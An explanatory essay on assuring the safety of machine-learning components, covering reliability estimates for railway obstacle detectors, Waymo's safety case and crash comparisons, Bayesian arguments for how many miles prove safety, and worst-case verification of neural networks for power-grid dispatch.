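Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a reliability model that makes the operational profile explicit. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and estimates the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from real use:

$$P(\text{misclassification}) = \sum_i w_i e_i,$$

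where $w_i$ is the share of real inputs that fall in cell $i$ and $e_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong.

The model estimates $e_i$ from evidence about robustness, meaning whether the network's answer stays correct when an input changes slightly. It assumes that images of different classes are at least a certain distance apart, so every image within a small enough distance of a labelled photograph should have the same label. Testers can then generate many variations of the photograph and calculate the proportion that the network gets wrong, without having to label each one. Dong and colleagues prefer this proportion to a yes-or-no verdict because almost no network is correct for every small change.

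A simplified example with three large cells shows why the weights matter:

| Conditions | Share of use | Error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Dusk | 9% | 1% | 0.0009 |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 0.0020 |

The total is 0.0038, and more than half of it comes from fog. If fog actually makes up 3% of use and daylight 88%, the total doubles to about 0.0078, even though the network is the same.

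The freight test also depends on these shares, because the database must contain each kind of obstacle as often as it appears on the track, but it doesn't list them for reviewers to question. Dong and colleagues' model is harder to apply to large images. Even with only two brightness ranges per pixel, a 100-by-100-pixel image has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible cells, so testers can examine only a tiny sample. The model also gives a probability per input, which engineers must convert into misses per obstacle and then per hour. Dong and colleagues tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles, where small experiments are easier to run than on a railway.

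### A safety case for a regional passenger train

The German project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, worked on a safety case for a driverless regional train. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report from Siemens Mobility by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, sets a target failure probability of 1% per demand, which is the edge of SIL 2. The report uses a probability per demand because regional trains meet dangerous obstacles less than once a year. The target matches a 1993 estimate that human drivers make an error 1% of the time.

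At one obstacle a year, a 1% failure probability amounts to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, 11 times the limit in the freight calculation. The passenger train's looser target is odd, since Gleirscher and colleagues justified their freight target by the small number of people a freight train endangers. Both groups cite an earlier project, ATO-Risk. Gleirscher and colleagues report that it found SIL 3 to be the strictest level needed and allowed weaker levels in some conditions, while Meller and colleagues report that it confirmed SIL 2.

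The failure rate also depends heavily on how often the freight train encounters obstacles. If it encountered one a year instead of two a day, a single two-channel module would fail about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour and nearly meet the limit without the other two modules. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the freight figure also includes spoiled images.

The safe.trAIn prototype included AI components that find the track, people and large obstacles. The architecture combines cameras with lidar, and AI with conventional detection methods. It follows objects over time, updating its estimate of each object's position and its confidence that the object exists. Some rules require matching detections from several sensors and others require a detection from only one, to balance missed obstacles against false alarms. The architecture divides the space around the train into three zones,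 and only objects in the innermost zone trigger an immediate safety response.

The partners tested the prototype mainly in simulation, because test runs on a working railway are expensive and hard to arrange. They listed 22 AI safety concerns, such as inaccurate labels and unreliability in rare situations, and looked for a measurable requirement to address each one. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies this method to the track detector. The project did not aim to produce a complete safety case.

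According to Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, the project could not show that it had dealt with four of the concerns:

- differences between synthetic and real images
- unreliability in rare situations
- uncertainty in the model's outputs
- changes in the data after the train enters service

Methods for detecting changes in the data exist, but nobody had applied them to this train. Zeller and Schnitzer also acknowledge that it may be unclear how a given concern affects the safety of the whole system, so experts have to judge what score is good enough. The formula in the freight calculation links the network's error to the hazard rate, but it covers far fewer of the ways a network can go wrong than their approach does.

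The two groups also disagree about how to obtain approval. EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults, but not against errors that a network has learned, so Gleirscher and colleagues would use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. The safe.trAIn partners kept the structure of an EN 50129 safety case and added evidence about machine learning. EN 50716, the 2023 railway software standard, remains an obstacle to both approaches because it explicitly recommends against using AI, according to Meller and colleagues.

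### Whether test images represent the line

Every error rate in these calculations comes from a set of test images and may be wrong for a railway line that looks different. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) found in *RailGoerl24* that there were still too few public railway images with people in them, and far fewer than for roads, so they published another dataset, recorded at a test centre in Görlitz.

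Peleska and colleagues address doubts about test coverage by making sure that the tests exercise every group of images the network distinguishes. This covers the network's own distinctions more thoroughly than the range of obstacles on a railway. If the image database contains no cows, for example, the tests can include every group without showing whether the network would detect a cow.

The safe.trAIn partners developed a standard way to describe a train's operational design domain, including weather, light and track features. This became the specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004. Developers can compare a test set with this description to find missing conditions, such as snow at night. They can fill the gaps with synthetic images, but would then have to show that results on those images also hold for real ones, which the project could not do.

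Another option is shadow mode, in which the detector runs on a train in normal service but does not control it. The AutomatedTrain project is testing Bosch's detector this way on the Stuttgart S-Bahn, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme. Shadow mode gives the best evidence about ordinary images, because they come from the line itself, but much less evidence about dangerous obstacles. At one obstacle a year per train, 100 trains would need three years to collect the 300 needed to support a 1% failure probability, even if the detector found every one. Someone would also have to notice any that the detector missed.

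Developers could collect cases faster by staging obstacles or counting harmless objects beside the track, but these may not resemble real emergencies. A runtime monitor could slow or stop the train when images look unlike the training data. The monitor would have to recognise unfamiliar scenes reliably, which Zeller and Schnitzer still list as a need.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Railways do not yet use AI for safety-critical obstacle detection, but several projects have run driverless trains on main lines or tested the technology for doing so.

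The Dutch infrastructure manager ProRail tested a self-driving freight locomotive with obstacle detection between 2020 and 2022 (ProRail, *Automatic Shunting*, 2023). On 24 October 2025, ProRail began a year of automated freight tests on the Betuweroute, a dedicated freight line. Railmarket's *ProRail begins one-year autonomous freight train testing on Betuweroute* reports that the plans included driver-supervised running and fully automatic running with remote monitoring. The wagons carried no commercial cargo.

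Another Dutch demonstration used a passenger train with stereo cameras and lidar. *D38.4* (2026), a report from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, states that the train moved between a yard and platforms, ran on the main line and coupled to other vehicles. Staff in Utrecht could take over by remote control if conditions ruled out automatic driving. Europe's Rail reports that the system detected buffer stops and other trains at a public event on the line between Enschede and Hengelo.

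AutomatedTrain also fitted its technology to a Siemens Mireo regional train. Railway International's *Siemens Mobility Achieves Milestone in AutomatedTrain Rail Project* reports that the tests covered automated dispatch, running on the line and parking in the depot. A Siemens executive told Global Railway Review that the project had shown that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. The partners describe their work as preparation for standards and future approval.

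The US Federal Railroad Administration approved tests of self-propelled freight wagons from Parallel Systems on tracks connected to the Port of Savannah in Georgia. The company expected to start commercial operations by 2026, according to AASHTO Journal's *FRA-Approved Test of Autonomous Rail System Begins*.

Demonstrations like these can show that the equipment works together, but they provide little evidence about rare misses. If a train stops for all of 30 different obstacles, the upper limit on its miss probability is still about 10% at 95% confidence, ten times the safe.trAIn target.

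## Waymo's driverless cars and evidence from the road

Driverless trains have not run far enough to reveal rare failures. Waymo's taxis have driven much farther, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has published the method behind its safety case and regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers. The comparison gives good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but much weaker evidence about deaths.

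### A safety case with unpublished targets

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to write a safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which describes Waymo's approach, quotes a definition that requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The standard sets no maximum crash rate. Developers choose their own targets, defend them in the safety case, and keep measuring performance once the product is in use. The standard also calls for an independent assessment.

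The top claim in Waymo's case is "absence of unreasonable risk". Below it, the case covers three kinds of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as driving too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service, such as a stranger getting into a car. Favarò and colleagues call their work a methods paper, and it doesn't include the evidence or the results.

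A second paper, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues' *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Causes of hazards, and whether measures against them are in place |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each requirement |
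| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that others start, compared with an alert, sober driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop improperly, get stranded or drive too slowly |
| Rules of the road | How often cars break traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
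| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injuries |
| Conservative severity | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | New risks that appear in service |

The people responsible for each method report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board can approve a release for only some conditions, introduce it gradually, or limit how many miles it may drive. If a release has a flaw that appears once in a million miles, a limit of 100,000 miles leaves about a 10% chance of encountering it. The limit reduces the possible harm, but the flaw will probably still be there when the board considers a wider release.

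Waymo did not publish its numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can currently combine all the different risks into one number, so the board weighs the twelve results by judgement. Zoox (2026), a rival robotaxi company, says it does calculate a total, covering risk from driving behaviour, the vehicle and operations, and checks that it meets the company's targets before each safety-relevant release. Such a total is easier to compare with a legal limit, but it is partly guesswork if one of its inputs, such as the chance of a successful cyberattack, has to be guessed.

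The people who write Waymo's safety case do not run the tests they describe, and another internal reviewer checks their work. This gives them some distance from the engineers, but they all work for Waymo.

### 82% fewer injury crashes

On its safety data page, Waymo reports these results through June 2026, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
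|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. About three of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. A count this small could be low by chance, but even if nine were typical, the reduction would still be about 84%.

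The human benchmark starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then makes three choices that affect the result:

- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods.
- It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.
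- It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's own rate is per vehicle, so the human rate has to be too.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police. The 68% figure depends on judgement, because the researchers had to decide which of Waymo's reports described such a crash, and they counted only 64 involving driverless cars.

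The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. Waymo's benchmark is also much higher in San Francisco, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, than in Phoenix, at 1.95. The overall reduction is too large for these differences to explain, but the figure for any one city is less reliable.

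IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

Streetsblog objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such drivers covered 5% of the miles and had 30% of the crashes, everyone else would crash about 26% less often than average, and Waymo's 82% reduction would become about 76% against them. The cars would still look much safer, though the real shares are unknown. Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

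Another limitation is that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, as analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out. The results provide little evidence about driving in snow, for example, because none of the cities in the comparison gets much of it.

### What the record supports on deaths

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, Americans died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, or $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. The rule for failure-free tests then gives

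$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death, at 95% confidence.

Waymo's cars have driven nearly that many miles, but people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. The Waymos do not seem to have caused either crash, but the human death rate also includes people killed by someone else's mistake.

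If those were the only two deaths by June 2026, a 90% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.13 to 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars could be anywhere from eight times safer than the national average to twice as dangerous. The comparison is also rough because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways. That figure counts each death once, although most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so counting every death in a crash that involved a Waymo makes Waymo look somewhat worse than it is.

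Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. Waymo also cites a simulation study of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence that the software can avoid crashes caused by human mistakes, but the study cannot reveal the kinds of mistake that only software would make.

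### Starting from the worst reasonable belief

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know before the car goes on the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. An engineer might defend "I am 90% sure that this car meets its design goal", but not the exact shape of a curve over all possible death rates. When there have been few or no deaths, that shape can determine the result.

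Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks only for the beliefs the assessor can defend. In their example, there are three:

- The engineering goal $\epsilon$ is a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, or $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ per mile.
- The assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the car meets this goal.
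- The rate cannot be lower than $p_l = 10^{-15}$, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. Zhao and colleagues proved a theorem that finds the one giving the lowest confidence in the claim that the death rate is no higher than $p$. If nobody has died, this worst prior allows only two possibilities. With probability $\theta$, the car only just meets its goal. With probability $1-\theta$, its death rate is just above $p$, so it fails the claim by the smallest possible margin and is as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable car. After $n$ miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

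$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 19 - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{p-\epsilon}.$$

The 19 is there because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. To show that a car is as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs this many miles without a death:

| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles needed |
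|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues report the results for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost exactly RAND's number of miles. One who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1 before any driving, so the 69 million miles only have to double them.

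The 90% therefore needs strong support. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and does not rely on machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Even so, being 90% sure that a new car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a bold belief. Waymo's injury crashes are lower by a factor of about six and its serious ones by a factor of about 19. These figures do not measure deaths, and many of the crashes were probably other drivers' fault, but they suggest that a factor of 100 would be hard to reach. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 point that the assessor has to start out nearly confident applies here too.

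A single death raises the miles needed by the assessor with 90% confidence from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. In the new worst case, a car that meets its goal has a death rate at the lower limit of $10^{-15}$, so a death is very strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. The lower limit made no difference without a death, but now it affects the result. With a lower limit of $10^{-12}$, the assessor needs about 0.9 billion miles. A company that wants to use this method after a death would therefore have to defend its choice of lower limit.

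Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one question, such as whether the death rate is below a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as what the average death rate will be. All of these calculations assume that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite earlier results showing that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

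### What a software update costs

Waymo regularly changes its software, so an assessor has to decide how much the old version's miles reveal about the new one. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this problem by adding one more belief: a confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death and the assessor was 90% confident that it met its goal. To make the same claim about the new version with 95% confidence, the new version needs this many miles of its own:

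| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

(For 80%, their formula gives a figure closer to 177 million.)

A 1% doubt greatly increases the miles the new version must drive because, under the worst prior, the old version was almost perfect in that 1% of cases and the new version is slightly too dangerous. Only miles on the new version can rule this out, since an almost perfect old version would also have had a clean record.

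With 80% confidence, the update needs more miles than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met its goal but has no such direct belief about the new one. If the engineers can make the same case for the new version as they did for the old, they may do better to assess it from scratch.

At five million miles a week, 19 million miles would take about a month and 170 million about eight months. A company that updates its software every month could never finish the longer test before the next update. The cars also carry passengers, so the public would be taking part in the test.

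Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for a reliable result. Pooling the miles is a sensible way to estimate how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but using them to predict the latest version's safety assumes with 100% confidence that no update made the car worse. Waymo relies on its twelve criteria instead to assess individual releases.

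The same theorem applies to a move to a new city, with $\phi$ as the confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous. A move from city streets to freeways is a bigger change, and few assessors could justify 99% confidence that the freeways are no more dangerous.

### When the log does not say what went wrong

The method also needs good records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a runtime monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one. In their example, a detailed log of 50,000 decisions records two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing between the two types.

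A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a good monitor averages two false alarms and 0.05 missed dangers per 50,000 decisions, while a bad one averages two of each. The assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor is good. Reading the coarse log lowers that confidence only to 81%, since even a good monitor could have four false alarms. Reading the detailed log lowers it to 4%, because a good monitor would hardly ever miss two dangers.

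Salako and Muhammad found that coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A company can avoid the problem by recording the type of each failure, but this takes work. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation that could be wrong.

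### Three cars in a construction zone

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

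Waymo replied that the incident on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, but it paused freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

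None of this would change Waymo's 82% figure, because the comparison excludes freeways and near misses. Even if one of the cars had killed five road workers on a city street, the table would show only one more injury crash, and Waymo's rate would still round to 0.67 per million miles.

The average also doesn't show that Waymo's cars can all make the same mistake. Three Waymos running the same software failed at the same closure, whereas if one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well get it right. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Shared software can also lead to recalls, because a defect usually affects every car running that version.

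The incidents are more damaging to the safety case than to the crash statistics. Under its field safety criterion, Waymo is supposed to detect new risks in service and act on them, suspending the service if necessary. The regulator's finding that cars kept entering construction zones after corrective action is a defeater for the claim that this process works, at least on freeways. It bears much less on city streets, where Waymo has most of its evidence.

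### Numeric criteria in Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU is unusual in suggesting a numerical safety criterion. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, gives a figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for existing road vehicles. The figure is indicative, so a manufacturer can argue for a different one.

Because the limit is per hour, the number of deaths it allows per mile depends on speed. At an average of 30 miles per hour, it allows one death per 300 million miles, compared with one per about 92 million for American drivers in 2013. At 15 miles per hour, which is more typical of a city taxi, it allows one per 150 million.

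Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 450 million miles at the lower speed. At that speed, Waymo's cars have driven for about 18 million hours. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than the limit would need about 7.5 million hours without a death.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but it sets no numerical target. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act's standard addresses Streetsblog's objection, because careful drivers do not drive drunk or use a phone at the wheel. But it is harder to check against crash data, since nobody knows how often careful drivers crash or how far they drive.

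The United States has no federal numerical safety threshold for driverless cars either. Federal law defines vehicle safety as protection from unreasonable risk, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports and can order a recall if it finds a defect. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo proposed in 2021 that federal regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and California based its freeway ban on repeated dangerous behaviour rather than a crash rate.

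## Neural networks that help run the power grid

Driverless taxis have enough minor crashes to measure a crash rate, but large blackouts are too rare to measure their rate in the same way. Grid operators mainly rely on rules they can check by calculation before anything goes wrong. A neural network that decides how much each power station generates could break these rules even when no equipment fails.

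### The grid's own reliability rules

The most important rule, known as N-1, is that the grid must keep working after the loss of any single component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two identical lines carry 60 MW each into a city, and each can carry 100 MW. If one fails, the other has to carry all 120 MW. The operator must therefore keep the total to 100 MW, half of what the lines could carry together. N-1 is deterministic, which means the grid passes or fails the test for each component regardless of how likely that component is to break.

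A second standard concerns whether there is enough generation. In much of North America, planners aim for a shortage on no more than one day in ten years, or an expected 0.1 days a year. Suppose a grid has a daily peak of 300 MW, and each of its 100 MW generators is out of service on 5% of days, independently of the others. With five generators, the grid falls short on an expected 0.42 days a year, which exceeds the limit. A sixth reduces this to 0.03 days a year, or about one day in 32 years. Britain's standard is set in hours and allows an expected three hours of shortage a year.

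Neither rule sets a tolerable rate of software errors, whereas railways set one for obstacle detection. N-1 also applies to only one broken component at a time, so it does not cover a model that sends bad instructions to 20 generators at once. A guaranteed limit on the size of an error fits these rules better than a failure probability does. If a neural network can never overload a line by more than 5 MW, the operator can leave 5 MW of that line's capacity unused.

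### Why operators want a faster answer

Operators choose how much power each generator produces by solving the optimal power flow problem, which means finding the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits of every generator and line. Suppose a city uses 100 MW. Power from a distant generator costs £20 per MWh but comes over a line that can carry only 80 MW, and power from a generator in the city costs £50 per MWh. The cheapest safe choice is 80 MW from the distant generator and 20 MW from the local one, at £2,600 an hour.

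A neural network's proposal of 82 MW and 18 MW is only 2 MW out, but it would overload the line. It also looks cheaper, at £2,540. The cheapest solution is usually at some limit, so a small error can easily cross it.

Wind and solar output is hard to predict, so grid operators want to calculate the best generator outputs for many scenarios, close to real time. This optimisation is slow with the full equations for alternating current (AC), which are nonlinear. A common simplification, called the DC version even though it still describes an AC grid, assumes constant voltages to make the equations linear. A trained network takes the demand at each point on the grid and calculates generator outputs almost immediately, without solving the optimisation problem.

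### Calculating the worst overload

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the largest violation that a trained network could cause for any demand within a given range. They used seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. For each grid, they solved the DC problem for 100,000 random demand patterns, varying each load independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 50 units on 80% of the results and tested them on the rest.

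Like the solvers for the ACAS Xu networks, their method treats each hidden unit as either on or off, but it looks for a maximum instead of a yes-or-no answer. If a unit's input sum $s$ lies between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, its output $z$ has to satisfy

$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge s, \quad z \le s - s_{\min}(1-b), \quad z \le s_{\max}\,b, \quad b \in \{0,1\}.$$

Setting $b = 1$ forces $z = s$, while $b = 0$ forces $z = 0$. The network becomes a mixed-integer program, which here is a set of linear constraints with some on-or-off variables. A solver then searches for the demand pattern that causes the largest violation.

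In the city example, suppose demand $d$ ranges from 60 to 100 MW and the network sets the distant generator to $d - 0.9\max(0, d-80)$. When the network's ReLU unit is off, the line carries at most 80 MW. When it is on, the overload is $0.1(d-80)$, which reaches 2 MW when demand is 100 MW. The average overload over the whole range is only 0.5 MW.

The difference is much greater on larger grids. These are the results for five of the seven, in megawatts, averaged over five trained networks per grid:

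| Buses | Maximum demand | Generator limits: average violation | Worst in samples | Worst possible | Line limits: average violation | Worst in samples | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 1.02 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
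| 300 | 23,526 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the average generator violation is 0.2% of maximum demand, but the worst is 24%, about the output of a nuclear reactor. The worst line overload is 33 times the largest found in the 100,000 samples. The 57-bus networks were proven not to overload a line anywhere in the range.

Random samples miss the worst cases because these lie at the edges of the demand range. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If each varies independently and uniformly across its range, the chance that all 99 are in the top or bottom tenth at once is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Errors can also add up at one generator, which supplies the difference between total demand and what the network assigns to the others. In 18 of the 35 trained networks, the worst generator violation occurred at that generator.

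Some of these demand patterns may never occur. A cold evening raises demand in most neighbourhoods together, but the calculation allows one neighbourhood to be at 100% and the next at 60%. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues that using verification to decide which networks to adopt takes a lot of computation and leads to overly pessimistic conclusions. That is a fair objection to rejecting a network on its worst case alone. But an operator who wants to dismiss the 998 MW case needs evidence that such demand cannot occur, which the average error does not provide.

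Venzke and colleagues partly remedied this by training the network on a wider range of demand than operators use it for. Narrowing the permitted range from 60–100% to 68–92% cut the worst cases on three grids to less than a fifth of their original size. Operators can easily check whether demand is within the narrower range, but that range excludes periods of highest demand, when mistakes may matter most.

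The proof may also have a gap. To save time, the researchers fixed about 56% of hidden units as always on or always off because those units never switched in the samples. A pattern outside the samples might switch one of them, so unless a separate calculation rules this out, the true worst case could be higher than the reported one.

### Larger grids and looser bounds

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) reduced the worst violations by building the grid's physical equations into training. By 2025, this research had extended to the full AC problem on grids of 57 to 793 buses, though models of large real grids can have tens of thousands. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs. One predicts the voltage at every bus and uses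 simple formulas to calculate all the other quantities. It ran 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver. The other predicts only the generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow calculation. It ran 40 to 140 times faster than the solver.

They also changed the training to reduce the network's worst violation as well as its average error. At regular steps, the software calculates a quick upper bound on the worst violation and penalises the network for it. After training, a slower tool tests whether the violation always stays below a chosen value, and repeats the test with higher or lower values to narrow down the worst case.

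These are the results for voltage in the design that predicts it everywhere. One unit is the grid's normal voltage, and each figure is the distance beyond the permitted range:

| Buses | Worst in 5,000 tests, new training | Proved upper bound, ordinary training | Proved upper bound, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
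| 793 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The new training helps a lot, but an excess of 0.35 is still far too high, since operators usually keep voltages within 5–10% of normal. Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operational limits on large AC problems, meaning that they obtained a bound for every limit, not that the networks respect every limit.

Unlike the earlier DC results, these bounds may be well above anything the network would do, because the tool often ran out of time. With ordinary training, the bound for generator output on the 793-bus grid was 3,820 units, or 382,000 MW on the usual scale, although the whole grid uses only 13,218 MW. The new training reduced it to 466 MW.

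Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can cap a generator's output at its limit. But if the cap removes 466 MW, other generators have to make up that power, which changes the flows on the lines. The proofs about those lines would no longer apply.

The consumption implied by the predicted voltages also has to match what customers use. On the 793-bus grid, total consumption was within about 1.3% of the correct value after the new training, but the average error at individual loads was about 15%, compared with 10.5% after ordinary training. Some lines have such low impedance that a 1% error in voltage causes a very large error in current.

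### Checking each action before using it

An operator can also check each action the network proposes as it arrives, instead of proving in advance that the network never proposes a bad one. This works for any learned controller, including one that decides which lines to switch on or off. A filter simulates the action on a model of the grid. If the model predicts an overload, the filter blocks the action and passes the problem to a conventional solver or a person.

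The second design in Giraud and colleagues' experiment already includes most of such a filter, because a power-flow calculation completes every answer. In tests on the 300-bus grid, the calculation showed line overloads of up to 1.77 units, or roughly 177 MW. The researchers only measured these overloads, but a filter could have blocked them. Verification could not have ruled them out beforehand, because verification tools cannot analyze the repeated steps of the power-flow calculation.

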